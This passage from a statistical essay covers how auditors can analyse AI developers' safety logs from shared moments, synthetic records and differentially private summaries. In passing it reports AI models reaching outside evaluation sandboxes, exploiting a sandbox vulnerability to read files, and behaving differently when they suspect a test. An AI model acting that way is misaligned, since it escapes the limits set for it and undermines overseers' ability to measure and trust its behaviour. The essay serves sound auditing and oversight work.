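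A mixed model allows for such correlation, but its ordinary standard errors depend on having described the correlation correctly. Hanada and colleagues show how to compute cluster-robust standard errors, which don't depend on this, from the same group summaries. For each group, let V be the covariance matrix of its outcomes under the mixed model, and let W = X′V⁻¹X and Q = X′V⁻¹y. The robust variance of the coefficients is

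(ΣW)⁻¹ × [Σ(Q − Wb)(Q − Wb)′] × (ΣW)⁻¹

where the sums run over groups. When only the intercept varies, W is (1/σ²) × [X′X − τ²/(σ² + nτ²) × ss′], where s is the column of the group's predictor totals. Q has the same form with outcomes in place of one set of predictors. The auditor therefore needs each group's own Gram matrix, and the cheaper release of 396 numbers would not be enough.

This basic version, called CR0, can be badly wrong when there are few groups, as the six-session example shows. The pooled regression gives a slope of 0.71 with an ordinary standard error of 0.35. The CR0 standard error is exactly zero, because the errors in each group, weighted by the distance of x from its average, happen to sum to zero.

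Hanada and colleagues list three corrections that multiply the variance by a constant. With K groups, N rows and p coefficients, the constants are:

- K/(K − 1) for CR1
- K/(K − p) for CR1p
- K(N − 1) / ((K − 1)(N − p)) for CR1S

With 26 sandboxes and seven coefficients, CR1 raises the standard errors by 2% and CR1p by 17%. CR1S is almost the same as CR1 in a large log. None of them changes a standard error of zero.

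CR2 and CR3 adjust each group according to how strongly it influences the fit. As noted earlier, Hanada and colleagues think they need individual records, but for a linear regression this is too pessimistic. CR3 is equivalent to refitting the regression with one group left out at a time:

b(without k) = (X′X − Xₖ′Xₖ)⁻¹(X′y − Xₖ′yₖ)

and adding up the squared differences from the full estimate. Group Gram matrices supply every term. In the example, leaving out either group gives a slope of −1, which is 1.71 away from the pooled slope, so the CR3 standard error is √(1.71² + 1.71²) = 2.4. That is a fair warning about an estimate of 0.71. (Some versions of CR3 scale the variance by (K − 1)/K, which gives 1.7.) CR2 for an ordinary linear regression also depends only on the group Gram matrices, so standard software will compute it correctly from artificial records that match every group.

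The auditor does need new information if records are correlated within groups that the developer didn't use for its summaries. For example, the auditor can't calculate standard errors clustered by customer from summaries by sandbox. Robust standard errors also leave the slope estimate unchanged, so they can't move a pooled slope from +0.71 to −1.

### Groups that nobody recorded

A developer can summarise a log by group only if it knows which group each session belongs to. In the four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers believed that the runs had no internet access. If the developer had filled in the network column from the test plan, it would have recorded all the runs involved as having no network access. A regression would then associate break-ins with a lack of network access, and splitting the log by that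 column would only make the mistake look more precise. The developer has to correct the column, for example from network traffic records.

All four incidents also occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner built. A column identifying the partner would show this immediately, but it would not show whether the misconfiguration, the tasks or something else about the partner's tests caused the incidents, because these factors occurred together.

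A log can also miss a whole group. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts that included a January 2026 incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A log built from that search would have undercounted that version's incidents, however the entries were grouped.

Whether the model suspects it is being tested is harder to record. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to judge whether the model took its situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts had a high score for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

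Such an unrecorded group can bias a comparison of versions. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 2% of the sessions they suspect are tests and in 10% of the others. If the older version suspects a test in 32% of sessions and the newer one in 43%, their overall misbehavior rates will be 7.4% and 6.6%, respectively. The newer version would look safer only because it suspected tests more often. If the developer added the suspicion score as a column, the auditor could adjust for this difference to the extent that the score is accurate. Without that column, the artificial log doesn't distinguish the two kinds of session.

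### Drift and changing definitions

Grouping records by time is relatively easy, because most logs have dates. The developer can send separate moments for each block of records, meaning one model version in one month. In the invented log, each block would need 28 numbers, so a year with 18 blocks would need 504. The auditor could then track the effect of autonomy on severity from month to month, or merge the months if the effect stays the same. The blocks are less useful for studying incidents, because 50 incidents would average fewer than three per block.

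Even monthly blocks can't separate the effects of two changes made at the same time. If version C replaced version B everywhere on 1 June, and the developer also changed its customers' default settings that day, the log contains no session with only one of the changes. The auditor needs a period in which both versions ran under the same settings. A developer could create one by keeping a small share of its traffic on the old version for a few weeks.

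Changes in what counts as an incident can be larger than changes in behaviour. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox (or trying to), using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. For the first and last of these, 杨 gives the following rates:

| What counts as an incident | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 |
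|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside, or trying to | not reported | not reported | 21% to 32% |
| Misaligned use | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

If a developer switched its incident flag from reaching outside to misaligned use, the rate for the newest models would fall by a factor of at least 13 even if their behavior stayed the same. Grouping by date would show the auditor when the drop occurred, but not how much of it came from a change in behavior. A separate yes-or-no column for each definition throughout the log would be better, and would add only about 20 numbers to the invented release.

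Some changes to a severity scale are reversible. If reviewers doubled all scores from June onwards, an auditor with separate moments for each period could halve the later severity means, halve severity's covariances with other variables, and quarter its variance. But if reviewers started to penalize conduct they had previously ignored, no such conversion would exist, and the developer would have to rescore some old sessions under the new rules.

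Comparisons between developers have the same problem, usually without a date to mark the change. When an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Another company might rate the same conduct higher. If one developer's scores were always twice another's for the same conduct, an increase of 0.3 points per autonomy level at the lower-scoring company would appear as 0.6 at the other. In a mixed model with varying slopes, autonomy would then appear to affect the two companies' AI models differently.

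Computing separate moments for each developer at least avoids mixing their two scales. The auditor can then tell whether severity rises with autonomy at each company, but not which company's models behave worse. To compare the companies, both sets of reviewers would have to score the same transcripts. These could come from a public test, so that neither company has to hand over its own.

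## Where does the match mislead when data are skewed, heavy-tailed or nonlinear?

A linear regression gives the same coefficients on the artificial log as on the real one, whatever shape the data have. But the auditor can't tell from the artificial log whether a straight line suits the real data. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets that show how different data with the same regression line can be. Each has 11 points, a mean x of 9, a mean y of 7.50 and a correlation of 0.816. All four give the line y = 3 + 0.5x, with a standard error of 0.118 for the slope.

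To read them as safety logs, suppose x is the number of hours an agent worked and y is the cost of repairing the damage it did, in thousands of dollars:

| Dataset | The points | Meaning in a safety log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A loose band around the line | Each extra hour adds about $500, with ordinary scatter |
| 2 | A smooth curve that peaks at x = 11 | Damage rises up to 11 hours and then falls, so the line overstates the cost of the longest sessions |
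| 3 | Ten points on a line with slope 0.35, and one far above it | A single expensive incident accounts for about a third of the slope |
| 4 | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 | The whole slope comes from one session |

An auditor with the original rows would report the slope in dataset 1, fit a curve in dataset 2, investigate the expensive incident in dataset 3 and draw no conclusion from dataset 4. If the auditor has only the means and covariances, they can't tell which dataset they are looking at. If they generate artificial records from a normal distribution, all four will look much like dataset 1.

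### Residuals that describe the random numbers

The hospital data contain a real example. Limpoco and colleagues reported the residuals of their mixed model for both sets of records. These are the figures for the version in which only the intercept varies between clinics, in units of the residual standard deviation:

| Residual | Real records | Artificial records |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −9.33 | −4.59 |
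| Lower quartile | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Median | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Upper quartile | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Largest | 1.19 | 3.75 |

The artificial residuals show no obvious problem, with a median near zero and similar spread on both sides. Half of the real residuals fall between 0.15 and 0.25, and a few lie far below that range. The outcome was the logarithm of the cycle threshold, which has a maximum of 45 rounds. Most tests probably found no virus and went into the data at or near that maximum. The residual of −9.33 corresponds to about 14 rounds, the lowest value the variable takes. The largest artificial residual corresponds to about 70 rounds, which is impossible.

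So a model with bell-shaped errors described this outcome poorly, even though every coefficient matched to the last printed digit. A plot of the artificial residuals would have shown the shape of the random number generator's output, not that of the real residuals. If the auditor uses uniform random numbers and the Cholesky method, with the outcome as the last column, all the residuals of an ordinary regression will lie between about −1.7 and 1.7, however extreme the real ones are.

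### Can richer models replace the plots?

Limpoco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think it matters less than it seems. They argue that reading residual plots is subjective, and that in very large samples patterns are hard to see and formal tests are sensitive enough to flag trivial problems. They add that non-normal errors do little harm to a linear regression if the analyst handles outliers properly. They recommend robust standard errors for unequal spread, and a comparison with richer models for curves and interactions.

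Anscombe's datasets can be used to test this advice. If the developer also shares the square of x as a column, adding it to the regression for dataset 2 raises the share of variation explained from 67% to almost exactly 100%, so the auditor can detect the curve without seeing the individual data points. In dataset 3, the share rises only from 67% to 68%, and the auditor has no sign that one incident is distorting the slope.

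In Dataset 4, x takes only two values, so its square is an exact linear function of x (x² = 27x − 152), and regression software cannot estimate separate effects for x and x². A careful auditor could work out from that equation that the two values are 8 and 19, and from the mean of 9 that only one record in 11 has the higher value. Few auditors would think to do this, and the method fails when x takes more than two values.

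Robust standard errors do worse. In dataset 3, the basic robust standard error is 0.133, barely above the ordinary 0.118, and the slope stays at 0.5. In dataset 4, the robust standard error drops to 0.034. The line passes exactly through the lone session at x = 19, so that session's residual is zero and the formula assigns it no error. An auditor who relied on this figure would conclude that a slope resting on one session was more than three times as precise as the ordinary formula implied.

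The advice therefore works for smooth curves that somebody anticipated, but not for single influential records. An auditor without the rows can't meet the condition that outliers be handled properly.

### Testing predictions on new data

Analysts often check a model by fitting it to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. Limpoco and colleagues list the loss of this check as another limitation. The auditor can split the artificial log in two, but the test will be too easy. Any chance patterns that a regression with many columns picks up in the real log are part of the shared covariances, so both halves of the artificial log will contain them. A model that learns these patterns from one half will therefore seem accurate when tested on the other.

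They suggest generating artificial data that resemble the original more closely, which means more work for the data holder. A linear regression can be checked with less work. The developer can divide the real rows into ten parts and share a Gram matrix for each, or 450 numbers in total for the invented log of 200,000 sessions. The auditor fits the regression to nine parts and tests it on the tenth, whose Gram matrix is enough to calculate the total squared error. Repeating this for each part gives exactly the same result as using the real rows. Sessions from one customer should all go into the same part, since otherwise the model is tested partly on customers whose data were used to fit it. The auditor could also fit the model to sessions from one half of the year and test it on the other half. However, the matrices give only the total squared error, which doesn't show whether the model fails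 on the most dangerous sessions.

### What logs of AI agents look like

Data on AI agents' work are heavily skewed. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for everyday work. These are usage logs, not safety logs, but a safety log would share some of their columns. Sessions had a mean of 101 tool calls and a median of 25, and the top 1% had about 1,438 or more. Costs were more skewed still, with a mean of $9.70 per session and a median of $0.61.

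These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 134 for tool calls. A synthetic column drawn from a normal distribution with that standard deviation and a mean of 101 would give more than a fifth of sessions a negative number of tool calls, and a larger standard deviation would give even more. The negative values do no harm to a linear regression, which needs only the sums. But replacing them with zero would raise the mean to about 119 and change the regression, and taking logarithms would fail for those sessions. The auditor should leave impossible values alone and ask the developer for any transformed column.

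Many columns are mostly zeros. For example, coding agents sometimes compact their context by replacing a long history with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found that 4.5% of Claude Code sessions included at least one compaction, and that those sessions averaged 2.4 each. Severity scores would probably follow a similar pattern. Suppose that at low autonomy 2% of sessions score 2 and the rest score 0. At high autonomy, the average could double because 4% of sessions score 2, or because 2% score 4. The slope is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether autonomy makes incidents more frequent or more severe. A yes-or-no column for severity above zero would distinguish these cases.

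Values in evaluation logs often have an upper limit as well. *ClawBench* (2026) gave AI agents 153 everyday online tasks and stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of time in 2% of its runs, and GLM-5 in 48%. Synthetic run times for GLM-5 would spread smoothly past the limit instead of piling up at it. A regression on the capped times tends to understate how much longer a harder task takes, and moment matching reproduces that error. The developer should therefore add a column marking which runs hit the limit.

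### How little two moments reveal about extremes

An auditor often cares most about the worst incidents, and means and variances are a poor guide to them. Here are two possible sets of severity scores for the 50 incidents in the invented log, assuming that every other session scored 0:

| Severity score | Incidents in log 1 | Incidents in log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22 |
| 2 | 49 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 |
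| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 108 and their squares to 296 in both logs, so the means and variances are equal. If the 50 sessions are alike in every other column, all the covariances are equal too. Yet log 1 contains an incident with serious real-world harm, while the worst incident in log 2 scored 4.

Cantelli's inequality gives the general limit. In any dataset, the share of records that lie at least v standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + v²). *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type* (2022) contains a short proof. Let Z be a record's distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Whenever Z is at least v, the quantity

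((1 + vZ) / (1 + v²))²

is at least 1. It is never negative, so its average can't be smaller than the share of records with Z ≥ v. That average is (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², or 1/(1 + v²).

At most 10% of values can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.13% under a bell curve. If the 200,000 sessions in the invented log last 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, anywhere from zero to 20,000 of them could last 90 minutes or more. The maximum occurs when 20,000 sessions last exactly 90 minutes and all the others last 23 minutes and 20 seconds. A bell-shaped synthetic log with the same mean and standard deviation would contain about 270 sessions of 90 minutes or more.

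The length of the longest session is even less certain. *How big should a Stress Shock be?* (2019) cites the economist Paul Samuelson's result that no value among N can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean. For 200,000 sessions the limit is 447 standard deviations, or about six days. The longest session could also be as short as 43 minutes, if every session lasted either that long or no time at all.

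A claim such as "fewer than 1% of sessions ran for more than 90 minutes" therefore can't be tested on an artificial log matched to means and covariances. The same goes for medians and other quantiles, and for any count of sessions above a threshold.

### More moments help only partly

The developer could share the kurtosis, which is the fourth moment around the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for data with heavier tails. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, calculated how much this extra number narrows the limits. For a kurtosis of κ and a threshold t that is far enough out, the largest possible share is

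(κ − 1) / ((t² − 1)² + κ − 1)

In the session-length example, that gives:

| What the auditor knows | Most sessions of 90 minutes or more | Highest possible 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 20,000 | 229 minutes |
| The same, and a kurtosis of 3 | 6,061 | 108 minutes |
| That lengths follow a bell curve | 270 | 77 minutes |

Even if the kurtosis equals that of a bell curve, up to 3.0% of sessions could be long, 22 times as many as under the curve itself. Adding a third moment of zero would lower that limit to 2.4%, according to a 1954 formula that Li and colleagues quote. If the kurtosis is 8.1 or more, matching it doesn't lower the limit at three standard deviations, which stays at 10%. Safety logs will often exceed 8.1, and the incident flag in the invented log has a kurtosis of about 4,000.

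Whether moments determine a distribution is known as the moment problem. A finite list of moments rarely determines one, with exceptions such as columns of zeros and ones. Limpoco and colleagues note that infinitely many artificial datasets can fit the same summary statistics. They welcome this because it makes the real records very hard to reconstruct, but it also prevents an auditor from recovering the shape of the data.

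For some distributions, even an infinite list of moments isn't enough. The lognormal distribution describes a variable whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It's a plausible model for agent logs: a lognormal with the mean and median number of tool calls that Zhu and colleagues found would have a 99th percentile of about 1,225, not far from the actual 1,438. For the standard lognormal density g(x), every density of the form

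g(x) × (1 + r sin(2π log x)), with r between −1 and 1

has exactly the same moments of every order. To see why, write t for log x. Calculating the k-th moment multiplies the bell curve in t by e^(kt), which moves its centre from 0 to k and rescales it. The sine wave repeats at every whole number, so it has the same position relative to the curve as before, and its positive and negative parts cancel.

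The distributions can still differ a great deal. About 19% of values in the lognormal lie between 1 and 1.65, compared with 31% in the version with r = 1. Between 1.65 and 2.72, the shares are 15% and 5%, respectively. *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem* (2017) credits Heyde with the first proof in the language of probability, in 1963. The example goes back to Thomas Stieltjes in the 1890s.

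One way to choose among the candidates is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable it is. Berg and Pedersen (2026), in *On the entropy of the log-normal distribution*, showed that this rule doesn't pick the lognormal, contrary to a claim from 2024, although the higher-entropy distribution they found is almost identical to it. In practice, the developer could more simply take logarithms before computing the moments. If the column is lognormal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the mean and variance of the logarithm determine the whole distribution.

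High moments of heavy-tailed data also depend on very few records. In 10,000 records from a bell curve, the largest should contribute about 0.8% of the fourth moment, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). By contrast, *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) found that removing one value from a series of S&P 500 returns cut the kurtosis from 21.51 to 15.37. In the session-length example, one 2,000-minute session would raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 430.

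A log's kurtosis can depend mainly on how much data it contains. *An Empirical Study of the Behaviour of the Sample Kurtosis* (2018) simulated a family of distributions with such heavy tails that the true fourth moment is infinite, and found that sample kurtosis grew in proportion to sample size. If two logs came from the same distribution in this family, one with 10,000 sessions could have a kurtosis of about 2,500 and one with 200,000 sessions a kurtosis of about 50,000. A difference in kurtosis between two developers' logs might therefore reflect only the sizes of the logs.

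### Regenerating the data

The precaution of building several artificial logs from differently shaped random numbers quickly exposes such gaps. For session length, with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 20, typical results would be:

| Shape of the random numbers | Sessions of 90 minutes or more | Longest session |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0 | 65 minutes |
| Bell curve | about 270 | about 120 minutes |
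| Skewed (exponential) | about 3,660 | about 260 minutes |
| Two values only | 20,000 | 90 minutes |

The number of long sessions changes from log to log, so the shared statistics don't determine it. A result that stays the same is harder to interpret, because it may depend on a feature all the generators share. Simple generators usually draw each column independently, which is why changing only the shape of the distributions didn't expose the unequal spread in the earlier network-access example. So the generators should also differ in how their columns relate to each other. One way to get unequal spread is to multiply the random numbers for severity by ten in rows where the random number for network access is high, then match the moments as usual, which keeps them exact. If the robust standard error changes, the auditor needs more information from the developer.

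For a single column, the auditor can calculate the whole range of answers consistent with the shared moments instead of trying a few examples. The auditor lists the possible values, such as every minute from 0 to 10,000, and uses linear programming to find the share of sessions at each value that makes the answer as large as possible, and then as small as possible, while matching those moments. Li and colleagues used a program of this kind, with 10,000 to 20,000 candidate values, to check their formulas. With several columns, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so it is more practical to try generators with differently shaped distributions.

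### What else to request

If an auditor knows that extremes matter, asking about them directly makes more sense than asking for higher moments. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (Ding, He and Zhu, 2026) treats the average of any chosen function as a moment. For example, if the function is 1 for sessions between 60 and 90 minutes and 0 for all others, its average is the share of sessions in that range, which is one bar of a histogram. The choice of functions determines which questions the auditor can answer reliably from the synthetic data.

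For the invented log, useful additions would be:

- the number of sessions at each severity score, which takes 11 counts if scores are whole numbers and describes that column completely
- the median and the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of tool calls and session length
- the number of sessions at zero or at a time limit
- the smallest, largest and quartile residuals of the main regression
- the average and spread of those residuals in several ranges of each important predictor
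- the main slope after removing the session that influences it most.

The developer can compute the residual summaries without a second round of requests if the analysis plan names the regression in advance. These summaries would easily have distinguished Anscombe's datasets. In dataset 2, the average residual is −0.84 for the three lowest values of x, 1.01 for the five in the middle and −0.84 for the three highest. Removing the most influential record lowers the slope from 0.50 to 0.35 in dataset 3 and makes the slope impossible to estimate in dataset 4.

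Histograms and percentiles describe one column at a time. They can show that 500 sessions lasted more than three hours and that 2,000 had the highest autonomy level, but not how many sessions had both. The auditor should ask for the joint count of any combination that would be especially dangerous.

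## What can the shared statistics reveal, and what does protection cost?

The means and covariances of 200,000 sessions reveal very little about any one session, but the same statistics for two or three sessions can reveal every value. Questions about incidents usually concern small groups of sessions, so some of the statistics an auditor most wants are the riskiest for a developer to share.

According to *Reconciling public health common good and individual privacy*, a synthetic record can match a real person on details an outsider already knows, and the rest of the record may then tell the outsider something new. But supporters of synthetic data often treat the risk of disclosure as negligible. *A Moment Matching Approach for Generating Synthetic Data* claims "no inherent disclosure risk" for its method, and *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection* (2023) says nobody can identify a person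 in fully synthetic data because no synthetic record corresponds to a real one.

*dsSynthetic*, which describes an add-on for the remote-analysis system DataSHIELD, argues that records simulated from means and standard deviations add no risk if users can already see those statistics. This argument fits moment matching better. Moment-matched records also add no risk if users can already see the moments, so a chance match with a real session reveals nothing extra. The risk to assess is whether someone can reconstruct the real rows from the moments.

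### From a Gram matrix back to three patients

The usual argument that sharing moments is safe is that infinitely many datasets fit them. Keret and Shojaie quantify this in *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression*. A table with n rows and p columns has np unknown values, but its Gram matrix supplies only p(p + 1)/2 equations, which leaves np − p(p + 1)/2 values free to vary. The invented log has about 1.6 million unknown values and 44 equations.

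That count assumes that the values can be any real numbers. If they can only be 0 or 1, far fewer tables fit. Hanada and colleagues found a cardiology clinic in the COVID-19 data with three patients and this Gram matrix:

| | Positive test | Male | Drive-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive test** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Male** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Drive-through** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For yes-or-no columns, the diagonal entries are counts, so one patient tested positive, one was male and none used the drive-through. The zero for positive test and male means that these were two different people. The three patients must therefore be a woman who tested positive, a man who tested negative and a woman who tested negative. Anyone who knows that a particular man was tested there now knows that his result was negative. Larger cases need a computer to search for a pattern of zeros and ones for each row that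 together match all the totals.

An integer program forced to match these moments with yes-or-no records would return the three real patients, because no other set of three records matches them. The claim of no inherent disclosure risk is therefore wrong for small groups like this one, which are common, since a quarter of the 70 clinics had four patients or fewer.

With three yes-or-no columns, means and covariances always determine a group of up to three records, apart from the order of the rows. Four is the smallest group that can be ambiguous:

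| Possible group 1 | Possible group 2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

In both groups, every column has two ones, and every pair of columns has exactly one row in which both are 1. The joint moment of all three columns differs, with a sum of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Higher moments thus make a release more revealing as well as more useful. They also expose the values in columns that aren't yes-or-no, because the first n moments of n numbers determine all n numbers. A release matched to order three, as for logistic regression, reveals every value in a group of three.

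### Small groups inside a large log

Keret and Shojaie think that recovering a record from pair counts is generally infeasible when a table has many more rows than columns, even if every column is yes-or-no. That is surely right for a typical session in a safety log, but it may not hold for incidents. In the invented log, the incident row of the Gram matrix holds totals over only 50 of the 200,000 sessions. If an auditor wants separate moments by version or month, those totals may cover only two or three sessions.

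Suppose version A had two incidents and the developer shares their moments. The mean number of tool calls is 400 and the variance is 20,000. The sample variance of two values has a divisor of one, so each value must lie 100 from the mean, and the sessions had 300 and 500 tool calls. Mean severity is 5 with a variance of 2, which gives scores of 4 and 6. The covariance is +200, so the session with 500 tool calls scored 6. The auditor now has both rows, and a newspaper report about one of the incidents might identify the customer.

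Large groups can leak too if the developer releases statistics more than once. Keret and Shojaie note that removing one row changes the Gram matrix in a way that reveals the row. If a correction deletes one session and the total number of tool calls falls from 4,000,000 to 3,999,640, that session had 360 calls, and the changes in the other totals give its remaining values. Suppose a developer shares the moments of three incidents, then finds a fourth, as Anthropic did, and releases updated sums. The difference between the old and new sums is the fourth incident's row. Releasing statistics for two subgroups that differ by one session reveals that session in the same way. Sending sums at full precision, which protects rare incidents from rounding errors, makes this subtraction exact.

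Some precautions have few drawbacks. The developer can set a minimum group size, release all the statistics at once and refuse requests for subgroups with nearly the same members. It also has to check what people can work out by subtraction, because withholding the moments of a group of three achieves nothing if the release includes those of the total and every other group. These rules block known attacks, but they don't limit what an outsider with unexpected background knowledge can learn.

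### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy does set such a limit. Take any two logs, D and D′, that differ in one record. A release procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, swapping one session for another can make an outcome at most 2.72 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. This guarantee requires randomness, so releasing an exact Gram matrix can't satisfy it.

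The Gaussian mechanism supplies the randomness by adding bell-curve noise to every entry. The noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, which is the most the whole matrix can change when one record changes. To measure the change, square the change in each entry, add up the squares and take the square root. The standard deviation of the noise is then

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Take five yes-or-no columns. Each record x adds the table xx′ to the Gram matrix, and the size of that table is the number of ones in x, at most 5. Replacing a record removes one such table and adds another, so Hanada and colleagues bound the sensitivity at 5 + 5 = 10. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is 4.845 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 48. (The bound is cautious. The largest change that can really occur is 5, from all ones to all zeros, so half the noise would do.)

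A true count of 10,000 would usually be reported to within 95, an error of less than 1%. A true count of 12 could easily be reported as 80, and would come out negative about 40% of the time. With this protection, an attacker who knew every other session, and that the last one was one of two possibilities, would guess which one correctly at most 54% of the time.

Noise also distorts averages much more when there are few records. If a column holds tool calls, capped at 2,000 and divided by 2,000 so that no value exceeds 1, noise of 48 amounts to about 97,000 tool calls. That shifts the average by half a call over 200,000 sessions, but by more than 1,900 calls over 50 incidents.

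This protects only a single session, but a customer may have hundreds. Hiding the presence of a customer with 300 sessions takes 300 times the noise, or about 14,500 per entry, which exceeds even the count of 10,000.

Keret and Shojaie report several objections to using differential privacy in healthcare. Its guarantee covers every possible dataset, but a hospital cares about re-identification in the one it has. The added noise can also spoil the analysis, and healthcare regulations haven't adopted the standard. For a single release of moments from 200,000 sessions, a developer could reasonably decide not to use differential privacy.

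In practice, though, leakage can come close to the limit that the guarantee sets. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) tested two widely used generators that build synthetic data from noisy counts. They ran each generator 5,000 times on a dataset of ten identical records and 5,000 times on the same dataset with one different record added. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, an attacker can in theory tell the two datasets apart at most about 58.9% of the time. The leakage they measured corresponds to about 58.5%. Earlier audits at this level of privacy had found no leakage because their methods were too weak. The attacker saw the noisy counts as well as the synthetic records, and an auditor who receives noisy moments would be in the same position.

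### What the noise cost in hospital data

Hanada and colleagues tried the Gaussian mechanism on mixed models, with each clinic adding noise to its own summaries. To check first whether noise stops reconstruction, they filled tables of 2 to 20 rows and 3, 5 or 10 columns with random zeros and ones, 10,000 times for each setting. Their attack rounded each noisy entry to the nearest whole number and then searched for a table that matched the rounded values. It often succeeded without noise, especially for small tables, but almost never recovered a whole table when the noise was moderate.

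They describe the strength of the protection by ε₀, which is easy to mistake for ε. For p columns, ε is 2p × ε₀, so ε₀ = 4 with five columns means ε = 40. At that level, one record could make an outcome about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely, so there is almost no guarantee of protection. Ding and colleagues, who use the same noise formula, assume ε is at most 1.

The reconstruction test shows protection against one simple attack, rounding. With the test's δ = 0.01, ε₀ = 4 gives noise with a standard deviation of only 0.78. That is enough to stop rounding, but an attacker who knew all but one of a clinic's records could tell with 99.9% accuracy whether the remaining record was all ones or all zeros. Even without that knowledge, searching for the table whose Gram matrix is closest to the noisy one would probably work better than rounding.

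Each clinic also shares the squares and products of its column totals, and the calibration doesn't appear to allow for how much these can change when one patient is replaced. In a clinic with 50 patients, all male, replacing one with a woman changes the Gram matrix's count of men by 1 but the squared total by 99, from 2,500 to 2,401. A clinic could avoid the problem by adding noise to the totals before computing the squares and products.

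Even this small amount of noise can ruin the standard errors. In a second simulation, 80% of the groups had 2 to 10 records and the rest had 50 to 100. The table gives the average estimated standard error for one coefficient, divided by the actual spread of the estimates over 10,000 repetitions. It should be close to 1:

| Number of groups | No noise | ε₀ = 16 | ε₀ = 12 | ε₀ = 8 | ε₀ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
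| 20 | 0.86 | 49 | 308 | 1,206 | 1,349 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 20 | 298 | 1,556 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 33 | 1,095 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 409 |

The standard errors were accurate at ε₀ = 8 with 200 groups, but about 50 times too large with 20 groups, even at ε₀ = 16. More groups help because the noise partly cancels. In theory, the extra squared error in the coefficients is proportional to 1/(Kε²) for K groups, so halving ε requires four times as many groups to keep that error the same. With 50 groups and ε₀ = 8, adding noise only to the three most sensitive columns reduced the standard errors from 298 times their correct size to 0.98 times.

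They then added noise to the hospital data 10,000 times at each setting. The shift is the distance between the coefficients with and without noise, and the standard errors are relative to those without noise:

| ε₀ | Median shift | 99th percentile of shift | Median standard error | 99th percentile of standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
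| 2 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 165 | 2.04 | over 17 million |

Hanada and colleagues conclude that meaningful privacy reduces efficiency only modestly. That is fair for ε₀ = 4 if stopping the rounding attack counts as meaningful privacy. At ε₀ = 1, which still means ε = 10 for five columns, the results collapsed in at least a tenth of the runs. They didn't try the conventional ε = 1, which would take ten times as much noise as ε₀ = 1. A safety log split into 20 or 40 test suites would have fewer groups than the 70 clinics, so the results would probably be worse at the same settings.

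### When the noisy statistics fit no possible log

Results collapse like this when noise produces a Gram matrix that no real data could have. Suppose 12 sessions had an incident, 15 ran with a safeguard switched off, and 9 are in both groups. After noise, the counts are 5, 8 and 30. The number of sessions in exactly one group would then be 5 + 8 − 2 × 30 = −47. The Cholesky method stops with an error because it would have to take the square root of a negative number. If the noisy matrix is barely possible instead, the regression formula divides by a number close to zero, and the coefficients and standard errors become very large.

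The standard repair starts with an eigendecomposition of the noisy matrix, which gives eigenvalues of about 36.5 and −23.5. Setting the negative one to zero produces the closest matrix that real-valued data could have, and loses no privacy because it doesn't use the original log again. The counts become 17.4 incidents, 19.2 sessions without the safeguard and 18.2 with both. Artificial records can match these moments only if their entries aren't limited to yes or no, because the count of sessions with both is higher than the count of incidents. The repair also makes the two columns exactly proportional, so a regression can't separate their effects.

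### Generalized moment matching

Ding and colleagues avoid impossible counts by fitting the noisy statistics with records that could exist. Their method, generalized moment matching, has four steps:

1. Choose the functions whose averages matter and a finite list of candidate records, both without looking at the data.
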